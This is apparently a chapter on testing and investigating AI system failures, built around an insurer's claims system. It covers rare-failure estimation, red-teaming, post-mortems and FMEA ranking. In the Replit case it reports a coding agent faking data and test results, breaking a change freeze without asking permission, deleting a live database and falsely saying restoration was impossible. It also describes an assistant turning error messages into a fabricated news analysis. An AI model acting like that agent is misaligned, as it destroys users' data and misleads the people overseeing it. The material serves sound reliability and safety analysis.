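*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are consistent on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark, built by researchers at Google, has 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related prompts.

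The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in a single try. When the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and related versions of a prompt, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among the 12 models in the paper's main comparison, the lowest consistency score was 18.6%, although all 12 scored at least 98.5% when one success per family of related prompts was enough. The weaker models were usually capable of the tasks but did not do them reliably.

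Part of such a fall is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If the insurer's system read single receipts that accurately, about 11% of claims with four receipts would contain at least one misread receipt.

Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. An insurer that uses models to read scanned documents should therefore not rely on extra reasoning to correct a misread receipt.

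The error rates are probably higher than they would be on a random set of easy questions, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and if a failure would seem absurd to an ordinary person. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often one will fail in practice.

### What it means to find no failures

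If a failure has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in about 1 of every 1,000 cases, a team that runs 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tests.

| True failure rate | 100 trials | 300 trials | 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
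| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. The limit is the rate at which the test would have had only a 5% chance of finding no failures, and it is close to 3 / *n* for *n* trials. No failures in 300 trials puts the limit near 1%. The insurer handles 10,000 claims a month, so this result is compatible with nearly 100 failures a month. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

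These figures depend on the trials being independent. Suppose the insurer runs ten claims 30 times each and sees no failures. If the fault depends on the claim, as the date fault does, the repeats add nothing, and ten claims without a failure give an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate. Repeating claims helps find intermittent errors, but finding a fault tied to a particular kind of document requires more varied claims. The limit also applies only to the mix of claims tested, so 300 domestic claims would give no information about American bills.

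### Letting a program do the searching

Most random tests cover cases that the system handles easily. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026) covers two alternatives: falsification, which searches for an input that makes the system fail, and methods for estimating how probable failure is. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes how the search works.

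Falsification needs a number that measures how close each test came to failure. For two simulated aircraft, it could be the shortest distance between them. The program changes the wind or adds errors to the sensor readings, keeps the changes that bring the aircraft closer, and stops when the aircraft break the separation rule. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, gave an example of this kind in which a series of observation errors leads a controller to steer two aircraft into a collision.

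The insurer could use the suspicion score to look for needless holds:

1. The program starts with a valid claim that has a score well below the threshold.
2. It changes a detail that should not matter, such as the currency, the date format or the number of pages.
3. If the score rises, it keeps the change and tries another.
4. If the score crosses the threshold, it records a failure.

The changes must leave the claim valid, since otherwise the hold would be correct. Researchers who test self-driving cars have a similar problem, because a simulated driver who ignores every traffic law can cause a crash that proves little about the car. Corso and colleagues describe one study that penalised such behaviour in its search for failures.

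A search can also return a failure that will never matter. Suppose one needless hold requires a bill in three currencies, scanned upside down and dated 29 February, a combination that the insurer might see once in a million claims. Another requires only an American bill, which arrives once in every 200. Most-likely failure analysis takes these probabilities into account and looks for

the *x* that maximises *p*(*x*), among all *x* that make the system fail

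where *x* is an input and *p*(*x*) is its probability in normal use. This search would favour the American bill.

Falsification often converges on a single failure mode (*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, 2023). After finding the date fault, the program might return a thousand variations of it. The team can fix the fault and search again, or penalise new cases that resemble earlier ones.

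### Estimating a rare failure from a biased sample

Importance sampling deliberately tests too many difficult cases and then corrects for having done so. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a NASA poster, give the standard formula:

failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all the tests that failed

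Here *q*(*x*) is the probability of choosing input *x* for the test. A failure on an input that is 50 times as common in the test as in real life therefore counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

Suppose the insurer suspects that its system invents evidence mainly in claims with more than 20 invoices, which make up 1% of all claims. The insurer tests the system on 1,000 claims, half of them with more than 20 invoices.

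| | More than 20 invoices | 20 or fewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real claims | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Share of test claims | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.02 | 1.98 | |
| Failures in the test | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Weighted failures | 0.80 | 1.98 | 2.78 |

The estimated failure rate is 2.78 / 1,000, or 0.28%, which means about 28 false files a month. Without the weights, the 41 failures would suggest 410 false files a month. A random sample of 1,000 claims would have included only about ten with more than 20 invoices, and the insurer would probably have seen at most one of them fail.

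The estimate depends heavily on one failure among the ordinary claims, which accounts for 71% of it. If that test had passed, the estimate would have been 0.08%, so the insurer should test more ordinary claims before relying on the figure. Importance sampling works well only if the tester oversamples the cases where most failures occur. Lipkis and Agogino warn that common ways of speeding up the search build in the expert's bias.

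These methods also do not certify that a system is safe. Corso told Myers, who was writing for a Stanford AI institute, that tests of whole systems were not yet enough for formal approval. Corso saw promise in testing components separately to learn how each one fails. The insurer would still need whole-system tests to catch an inversion.

### Why a red team's success rate is not the rate in use

Importance sampling can correct for a biased test because the tester knows how much more often each case appears in the test than in real life. A human red team rarely knows this. If an experienced investigator makes the system fail in 40 of 200 attempts, the 20% failure rate depends on her skill, her patience and the claims she chose. The rate can help the insurer compare two versions of the system if equally skilled people spend the same time on each, but it does not predict how many customers will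 complain.

The success rate of a single attempt can also understate the danger, because a fraudster, unlike an honest customer, has a reason to keep trying. If each attempt works only 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts works is 64%.

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), automated searches that optimise for failure can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss common ones by searching among the wrong kinds of input.

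### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users may send billions a day. Jones and colleagues try to account for this difference in scale by measuring the probability that each prompt produces a bad output, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt with a 10% chance of a bad answer and a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance can both give safe answers when each is tried once.

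For each prompt, the researchers either sample many answers or calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text. They take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fit a straight line:

−log(−log *Q*(*n*)) = *c* + *k* log *n*

Here only one prompt in *n* has a probability of *Q*(*n*) or higher, and *c* and *k* are the line's intercept and slope. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of prompts.

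Suppose the insurer applies the method to invented invoices, using 1,000 test claims.

| Share of claims at or above this risk | Chance of an invented invoice | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1% | 10⁻² |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 10% | 10⁻¹ |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 32% | 10^−0.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 56% | 10^−0.25 |

In this example, the exponent halves each time the number of claims rises tenfold. The riskiest claim in a month of 10,000 would have about a one in three chance of producing an invented invoice. Yet if the insurer had run each of its 1,000 test claims only once, it could easily have seen no invented invoices.

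Risk can also accumulate across many inputs even if none is especially dangerous. If each of 10,000 claims had a one in 10,000 chance of producing an invented invoice, the chance of at least one would be 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over a wider range of test sizes and models. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to release an unsafe model.

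If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten, then when it predicts 1%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. That may be precise enough to decide whether a risk deserves attention, but not to say how many customers it will affect. The forecasts also depend heavily on the ten riskiest prompts in the sample. The researchers checked the forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, and assumed that later prompts would come from the same mix and that users would not adapt to the model's answers. Fraudsters do adapt, so the insurer should trust a forecast about honest customers more than one about fraudsters.

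The forecasts can also help a team decide how to spend its testing budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheaper model that could write many test prompts and a better one that could write fewer. Following the forecasts led to the right choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the choice made a large difference, the figure for the forecasts rose to 79%.

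### The dispute over red-teaming's value

Critics object more to the claims companies base on red-teaming than to the search for failures itself. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined recent exercises in the AI industry and surveyed the research literature. They found it unclear what red-teaming means, what role it should have in regulation, and how it relates to the older cybersecurity practice of the same name. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater".

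Selective reporting makes the problem worse. If a company announces five failures it has fixed, but not how many attempts it made or which failures it did not fix, outsiders cannot judge how thorough the search was. Feffer and colleagues propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises, and an insurer could also use them when reading a supplier's safety claims.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current AI red-teaming is too narrow because it concentrates on technical weaknesses in models. The paper traces red-teaming from military war games to cybersecurity and describes it as an exercise in critical thinking about whether a proposed solution suits a complex problem. It also says that red-teaming of any sort is only a small part of the tools that AI safety needs. A broader exercise at the insurer would test whether two investigators can check 670 holds a month, as well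 as whether the model invents invoices.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, acknowledges the scepticism and responds with eight lessons from experience, illustrated by case studies. The team starts from what a product can do and where people will use it, then imitates realistic attacks on the whole product, not just the model inside. It separates red-teaming from benchmarking because a red team can discover new kinds of failure, while a benchmark measures those already defined. Automation lets the team test more, but people still have to decide what to look for and judge harms that depend on culture or specialist knowledge. The team also found that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and it regards securing an AI system as never complete.

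These lessons are useful, but they come from a company describing its own work. They are good evidence that red teams find real faults, but weak evidence of what share they find. The two sides are close on the main point, since neither thinks red-teaming is enough by itself. The criticism about reporting is harder to answer, because experience inside a company does not help an outsider who sees only the announcement.

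The insurer could measure its red team by planting faults, much as it would to measure its reviewers. If engineers put 20 faults into a copy of the system and the team finds 12, it has found 60%, although with so few faults its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. A supplier that published this figure, its definition of failure, the number of attempts and the failures it had not fixed would still tell a buyer much more than one that said only that it had red-teamed the product.

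## Investigating failures that have happened

Some failures will get past every test and reach customers. A post-mortem is an investigation of how one such failure happened and why nobody stopped it sooner. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a strict version that the operators of one AI agent system had to complete before they repaired anything.

### The steps of a post-mortem

Suppose a customer complains to the insurer on 2 June that her travel claim has been on hold for six weeks. Hers is the American bill dated 04/03, which the system read as 4 March. The investigation could go like this:

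1. Save the trace before anyone repairs or restarts the system. Here that means the scanned bill, the date the program stored, the suspicion score, the file and the version of each program.
2. Rebuild the timeline, from the earliest cause to the complaint.
3. Separate what triggered the failure, what spread it and what hid it.
4. Ask why it happened now and not before.
5. Record how long the failure stayed silent and who noticed it.
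6. Add the failure to the failure table, with a test that would catch it next time.

| Question | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|
| What triggered it? | An American bill dated 04/03 |
| What spread it? | One date rule handles every document, and each hold counts against the customer's next claim |
| What hid it? | The file gave a plausible reason, and the investigator did not open the bill |
| Why now? | The insurer began selling cover for trips to the United States in March |
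| How long was it silent? | 64 days |
| Who noticed? | A customer |

Her own claim went on hold on 21 April, 42 days before she complained, but the problem had gone unreported for longer. A search of the records shows that the program first misread an American bill on 30 March.

The timeline also shows a warning that nobody used. Clerks had been correcting the fault by hand for two months, and nobody had asked them why. A program that puts the day first cannot read 04/15, because there is no fifteenth month, so it sends the bill to a clerk, who types in the right date. This happens for 221 of the 365 dates in a year. The program misreads another 132 without flagging an error, and it reads the other 12, such as 04/04, correctly because the day and month are the same number.

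Wu calls the three layers in step 3 the trigger, the amplifier and the concealer, and found all three in nearly every incident. If a repair fixes only the trigger, such as by asking this customer for a retyped bill, the system can still fail when another trigger occurs. Triggers are endless, but an organisation can find and fix the parts of its system that spread and hide errors.

### Eight weeks of silent failures

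Wu's system is a personal assistant that has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It uses language models from eight providers, runs about 40 scheduled jobs, and sends digests and analyses to its user through messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, it had 22 failures during which every automatic indicator stayed green. MAST, by comparison, draws on recorded task runs, where a failure usually appears as a wrong or unfinished answer.

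The study sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | The Mac's version of a standard tool rejected certain characters, which stopped a monitoring program for seven days |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
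| Errors swallowed or diluted | 5 | Three programs in a row stripped the cause from an error, so the user saw only "502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | 4 | A language model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Missed operational steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Developers wrote, tested and installed a daily job, but nobody added it to the schedule |

According to the study, the silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, although it also describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a file the software reserved for a mode in which the model answers with a fixed code word when it has nothing to report. Another program deleted that code word from outgoing messages, so the user saw no reply to any message, even though each component was working as designed.

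The 60-day failure affected backups to an external drive. The operating system was denying both the scheduled program and the diagnostic tools access. The tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six other explanations before finding the denials in the operating system's log. An investigator who gets an empty result needs to know whether there was nothing to find or the tool was blocked.

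A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures, from signs such as a shallow digest or a report that never arrived. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 rule checks, which kept passing during most of the incidents. The tests discovered almost none of the failures, partly because of how the study chose its cases, since a failure that a test caught early never became a silent incident. The 70% figure is better evidence, and it led to a weekly half-hour in which the operator reads the output as a user would and may not write code.

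### How an error message became a "platform crisis"

One of the four fabrications was about Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A nightly job used one language model to extract points of interest from about 290 notes and another to find themes among them.

1. A malformed character in text from the web interrupted a program while it was writing a request to the first model.
2. The incomplete request came back with the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
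3. A logging function wrote this error to the channel that carried the results, and the next program stored it as if it were a point from the notes.
4. The second model, asked for themes, received error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. The most important repair was a single instruction that sent log messages to a separate channel, so they could no longer mix with the results. Searching the stored notes for "HTTP Error" would also have caught this case, so the blindness was incidental.

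Wu calls this kind of wrong but correct-looking output "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into fluent, false output that suits the context. In another example, a digest wrongly announced that the user's software had been publicly released. The model had received a list of relevant research papers without a label identifying their source, and inferred that the project had launched.

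The study presents this class of failure as specific to systems that generate language, but in one of its own examples the failure came from an ordinary script. When a model call failed, the script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it. The insurer's older software could fail in a similar way, for instance by replacing an unreadable amount with the average for that type of claim.

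### What the rule checks prevented

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and asked whether the rule checks could have caught each one beforehand, and whether the checks added afterwards would stop it from happening again.

| Question | Incidents, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Would the existing checks have prevented it? | 0 |
| Would they have given a partial warning? | 2 |
| Do the new checks block a recurrence, at least by half? | 13 (87%) |

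In 12 of the 15 cases, the checks missed the failure because nobody had thought to check that part of the system. This is a reason to keep adding checks after each post-mortem, but also to expect them to catch few new kinds of failure. The 87% includes partial protection and rests on the operators' judgement. It doesn't mean that 13 failures recurred and the checks stopped them.

Writing down a lesson was not enough to prevent a repeat. After the operators fixed a missing line in one program, an automatic tool introduced the same mistake in eight others two days later. None of the mistakes for which they added automatic scans of the whole code had recurred by the end of the study, although eight weeks is a short time to judge.

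These results come from one system, and its operators classified the incidents without an independent rater. One of the operators was Claude, the AI model, which also helped write the post-mortems and drafted the paper. The user may have been unusually attentive. The 22 incidents include only failures that somebody found, so any still undetected in June are missing, and some failures may have gone undetected for more than 60 days. The study is good evidence that a system can pass thousands of tests and still have serious failures, but the 70% and 87% figures could be very different in other systems.

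### The Replit agent

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in an incident that shows how several kinds of failure can combine. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), he found that it had been covering up faults with fake data, fake reports and false test results. Soon afterwards, the agent deleted the database. The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) reports that records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies were lost.

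| What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| The agent produced fake data and false test results | Wrong output that looks right |
| It ran commands during a freeze on all changes and deleted the database | Overuse |
| It did not ask for permission, although Lemkin had told it always to ask | Underuse |
| It replied that restoring the database was impossible | Wrong output that looks right |
| Lemkin at first believed this | Overuse by a person |

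The restoration worked when Lemkin tried it. He later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

The agent broke Lemkin's freeze with the deletion and again on 20 July. This might suggest an inversion, but two breaches are not enough to show that the instruction made changes more likely.

Many retellings add that the agent invented 4,000 people to hide the deletion. Huang's *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026) gives this version and attributes the story to Fortune, but Fortune's report of 23 July 2025 doesn't mention the fictional people. The Register lists them among the agent's other errors, which Lemkin described in a video. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) connects the fake data with hiding bugs. An investigator needs to know when the agent invented the records, because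 they would have helped to hide the deletion if they came after it, but would have been a warning that the agent's output was unreliable if they came before.

The trigger for the deletion is uncertain. The agent's explanation was that it had panicked when database queries returned nothing, but an agent's account of its behaviour needs checking against the log like any other output. The reason the error could spread is clearer, because a Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express that developers had needed to separate the live and development databases by hand. Replit made the separation automatic and promised better restoration and a planning-only mode for the agent.

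TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's chief executive also said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. That lack of access could explain the agent's false answer about restoring the data. The quick-start guide quoted by The Stack described how to return an app and its database to an earlier state, so Lemkin could have checked the answer against the guide, which the agent had not written.

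Huang argues that investigators should ask exactly what the person authorised, but too often ask who gave the agent too much authority. A user approves a task, the software permits individual commands, and the harm comes from a sequence that nobody approved as a whole. Huang's question is useful in a post-mortem, although in the Replit case a narrower repair would have been enough. Blocking the agent's access to the live database would have prevented the deletion, whatever the user had approved.

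### Finding the decisive step in a long trace

A trace may contain dozens of steps and several mistakes, most of them harmless. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which the run fails as recorded but succeeds if step *t* is corrected

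In the insurer's case, correcting either the date or the final decision would have got the claim paid. Under the definition, the date is the error that counts because it came earlier. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the system decided on it.

This work is slow, and people find it hard to agree on the answers. Three experts took 84 hours to label the 184 failed runs in Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset, about 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64 on the step.

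Language models did much worse at first. In the 2025 tests, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with an average of 11.6% for random guessing. On the longest traces, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Later methods are considerably better. *FALAT* (2026) found the exact step in 46.0% of the runs by automatically generated teams of agents and 29.1% of the harder runs by a human-designed team. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 52.7% on the whole dataset. Its method first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps backwards and forwards. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12 but gave a wrong total at step 19. The map led to step 16, where the agent had left a film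 out of a comparison.

| Method, using the model GLM-5.2 | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the whole trace and ask | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| *DeFA* | 52.7% | 71.7% |

The gain in exact answers is large for a program that repairs agents automatically. It matters less to an investigator who will read the neighbouring steps anyway, because simply asking the model gets almost as close. *DeFA* reached 80.3% on another set of runs, but researchers had planted the errors in those runs, and simply asking the model also did well, at 69.7%.

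High scores can also come from patterns in the labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that reads nothing and always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the failures they examined. Most of those failures were omissions. The agent gave up, and by convention the labels marked that point as the decisive step. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that simple cues can match or beat GPT-4.1 on several such benchmarks.

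A better test of a diagnosis is to correct the step and run the agent again. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated online shop. They restored the state before the suspected step, replaced one action and let the same agent continue five times. They also continued five times from the original action, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without help:

repair score = success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action

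In one run, most of the models chose to correct an email at step 43. With the correction, the agent usually succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five without it, which gave a score of 80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier and scored −60, because the agent never succeeded with the change but succeeded three times without it.

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points on 62 failures, though its lead over the others could be due to chance. There were five failures that no model repaired. Models that were good at explaining failures were not always good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it examined finished runs, but 30.6 when it had to step in during the same runs without knowing that they would fail.

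The insurer could use replay to investigate an invoice that the system invented. If the analyst suspects that a blurred scan caused the error, they can run the system 20 times with the original scan and 20 times with a clear one. If the system writes an accurate file in 4 runs with the original and 19 with the clear scan, the clear scan raises the success rate by 75 percentage points. Without the runs with the original, the analyst would credit the clear scan with all 95. The insurer can do this only if someone saved the documents, settings and program versions when the failure was discovered.

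### Breaking the system on purpose

Fault injection means introducing a known fault to see how a system and its alarms respond. Researchers use it to test methods of diagnosis because the cause of each resulting failure is known. *CatchBench* (2026) describes 12,326 agent runs with injected errors, drawn from 26 benchmarks.

It can also reveal safeguards that do nothing. Wu's operators had to test each new check by breaking the rule it was meant to enforce, watching for the alarm and then undoing the damage. In one of these tests, the alarm didn't go off because the program that ran the checks was reading their instructions from the wrong field. As a result, 67 checks had been running empty commands and passing for months.

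The insurer could break three things in a copy of its system:

| What the analyst does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Adds a citation of a page that does not exist | The citation checker blocks the file |
| Switches off the citation checker | An engineer gets a warning that files are going out unchecked |
| Removes the checker's access to the scans | The checker reports that it cannot read them, instead of finding no errors |

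The warning has to travel by a route that the fault cannot block. If the insurer's alerts pass through the claims system, they will not reach anyone when that system is down.

Like planted errors, injected faults are limited to failures that somebody has thought of. In a larger trial, Wu's system detected all 16 injected faults, but only after the operators added checks for the ones it had missed. Ten of the 16 repeated known incidents.

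### Public databases and reporting duties

Public incident databases rely heavily on news reports. The AI Incident Database groups several press articles about the Replit deletion under one entry. That case became public because the victim posted about it as it happened. A customer whose insurance claim is on hold for no good reason will probably write to the insurer, so no journalist will hear of it.

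Database entries can also be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), from a monitor that uses AI-generated summaries, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. Analysts who find examples in a database should read the original reports before copying a cause or effect into a failure table.

Legal duties to report cover a narrower range of events. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 days if somebody has died. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems beyond their original start date of August 2026. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss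 of control over a model, within 15 days. A needless hold on an insurance claim would probably meet neither law's definition. These deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, so a failure that nobody notices doesn't trigger them.

Incident databases can understate the share of failures that are silent, because people notice fewer of them. As an invented example, suppose 500 failures are obvious and 500 are silent. People eventually notice all the obvious ones and a fifth of the silent ones, and a tenth of the failures they notice reach a database. The database will contain 50 obvious failures and 10 silent ones, so silent failures will make up 17% of its entries, although they are half of all failures. In Bajaj's collection of public incidents, about half were silent even after this kind of filtering.

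## Ranking the failures and deciding what to fix

Guide words, catalogues, red-teaming and post-mortems all add rows to the insurer's failure table, and nobody has time to fix every one. The traditional way to choose an order is the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Each factor runs from 1 to 10, so the RPN runs from 1 to 1,000. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure happens. Detection is how hard the failure is to catch, so a 10 means no existing check would find it.

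### Scoring the four failures

Published scales link each occurrence score to a failure rate. In iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference*, which reproduces a car industry scale, a failure in 1 of every 20 cases scores 7. A rate of 1 in 400 scores 5, 1 in 2,000 scores 4, and 1 in 15,000 scores 3. The insurer's team takes the closest rate for each failure:

- **Invented invoice.** Earlier tests suggested about 28 false files a month, or 1 in 357 claims.
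- **First invoice only.** In the past year the insurer discovered eight frauds that it had paid because the system ignored the later invoices. That is 1 in 15,000 claims.
- **American date.** The date rule causes five needless holds a month, or 1 in 2,000 claims.
- **Reversed ranking.** This has never happened, so the engineers guess that it would affect one monthly release in 400. They now run known frauds through each new version before release, which would expose most reversals.

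| Failure | Kind | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented invoice | Wrong output that looks right | 6 | 5 | 9 | 270 |
| First invoice only | Underuse | 5 | 3 | 10 | 150 |
| American date | Overuse | 4 | 4 | 6 | 96 |
| Reversed ranking | Inversion | 9 | 5 | 2 | 90 |

On these scores, the team would start with the invented invoice and leave the reversed ranking until last.

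### Why the product is unreliable

The severity, occurrence and detection scores are only ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Their product, the risk priority number (RPN), therefore has no fixed meaning. A catastrophic failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 has an RPN of 40, while a moderate one with three 5s has an RPN of 125. A common rule of thumb is to act on every RPN of 100 or more, and a company that followed it would fix the moderate failure and leave the catastrophic one.

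The steps between ranks are also uneven. On the iGrafx scale, moving from 9 to 10 raises the failure rate by half, while moving from 2 to 3 raises it tenfold. Other scales divide the rates differently. In *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, a reference card for engineers, a rate of 1 in 2,000 scores 3 instead of 4. With that card, the American date's score drops to 72, below the reversed ranking's 90, although neither failure has changed.

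Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe further oddities of the RPN. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and the highest below 1,000 is 900. An RPN of 120 can come from 24 different combinations of scores. A small disagreement about one score can also change the RPN a great deal. Raising severity by one point adds 64 if the other two scores are both 8, but only 24 if they are 3 and 8.

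Adding the scores would make more sense than multiplying them, at least for occurrence, because each step up the occurrence scale already multiplies the failure rate. Kornek and Bert (2024), in *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, propose a weighted sum in which severity counts at least as much as occurrence, and occurrence at least as much as detection.

### Action Priority

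In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the German carmakers' association, VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with Action Priority tables (AIAG, 2019). The team looks up the combination of scores in a table instead of multiplying them, and gets a rating of High, Medium or Low. A High rating requires an action or a written reason why the existing controls are enough. A Medium should lead to one or the other, and a Low requires neither.

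The table below condenses the matrix for the handbook's ratings in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022). D is the detection score. A severity of 1 always gives a Low rating.

| Occurrence | Severity 2–3 | Severity 4–6 | Severity 7–8 | Severity 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Low, or Medium if D is 5 or more | Medium, or High if D is 5 or more | High | High |
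| 6–7 | Low | Medium, or Low if D is 1 | High, or Medium if D is 1 | High |
| 4–5 | Low | Low, or Medium if D is 7 or more | Medium, or High if D is 7 or more | High, or Medium if D is 1 |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Low, or Medium if D is 5 or more | Low, Medium if D is 5 or 6, High if D is 7 or more |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Barsalou's matrix lists High for a severity of 7–8, an occurrence of 6–7 and a detection rating of 1. However, Medium fits the totals that Kornek and Bert report for the whole table, which are 318 High, 214 Medium and 468 Low.

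For the insurer, the reversed ranking moves from last place to first, as the only failure rated High. The invented invoice is Medium and the other two are Low. But the result still depends on fine judgements, because a severity of 8 instead of 9 would make the reversed ranking Medium. Action Priority also doesn't fully solve the problem of the catastrophic failure, since scores of 10, 2 and 2 are rated Low, the same as three 5s.

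The new method saves work only for a company willing to leave Medium failures alone. Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of scores, of which 32% were High and 51% had an RPN of at least 100. High and Medium together made up slightly more than half.

Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 ways radiotherapy could go wrong. The traditional method selected failures with an RPN in the top quarter or a severity of 8 or more, and Action Priority selected those rated High or Medium.

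| How the researchers combined the nine sets of scores | Selected by the traditional method | Selected by Action Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each score | 24 | 8 |
| Lowest occurrence, highest severity, average detection | 30 | 7 |
| Highest of each score | 30 | 38 |

The researchers preferred Action Priority because it took less than half the time and its result for one failure didn't change when they added others to the list. They also considered it less sensitive to differences in scoring, but there is reason to doubt this because the number of failures it selected in the table ranged from 7 to 38. In the middle row, which they used for their main analysis, Action Priority did not select a collision with a patient, which had a severity of 9.

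### Expected loss

Kmenta and Ishii, in *Scenario-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis Using Expected Cost*, recommend replacing the ranks with probabilities and costs. For each failure, the insurer can calculate

expected loss = cases per month × share that the checks miss × cost of each case

As before, a needless hold costs £50 and a missed fraud costs £950. Suppose a false file costs £100, because the customer has to contest evidence that doesn't exist. A month with a reversed ranking would cost £180,000 more than a normal month.

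| Failure | Cases per month | Share missed | Cost of each | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented invoice | 28 | 90% | £100 | £2,520 |
| First invoice only | 0.67 | 100% | £950 | £633 |
| American date | 5 | 80% | £50 | £200 |
| Reversed ranking | 0.0025 | 10% | £180,000 | £45 |

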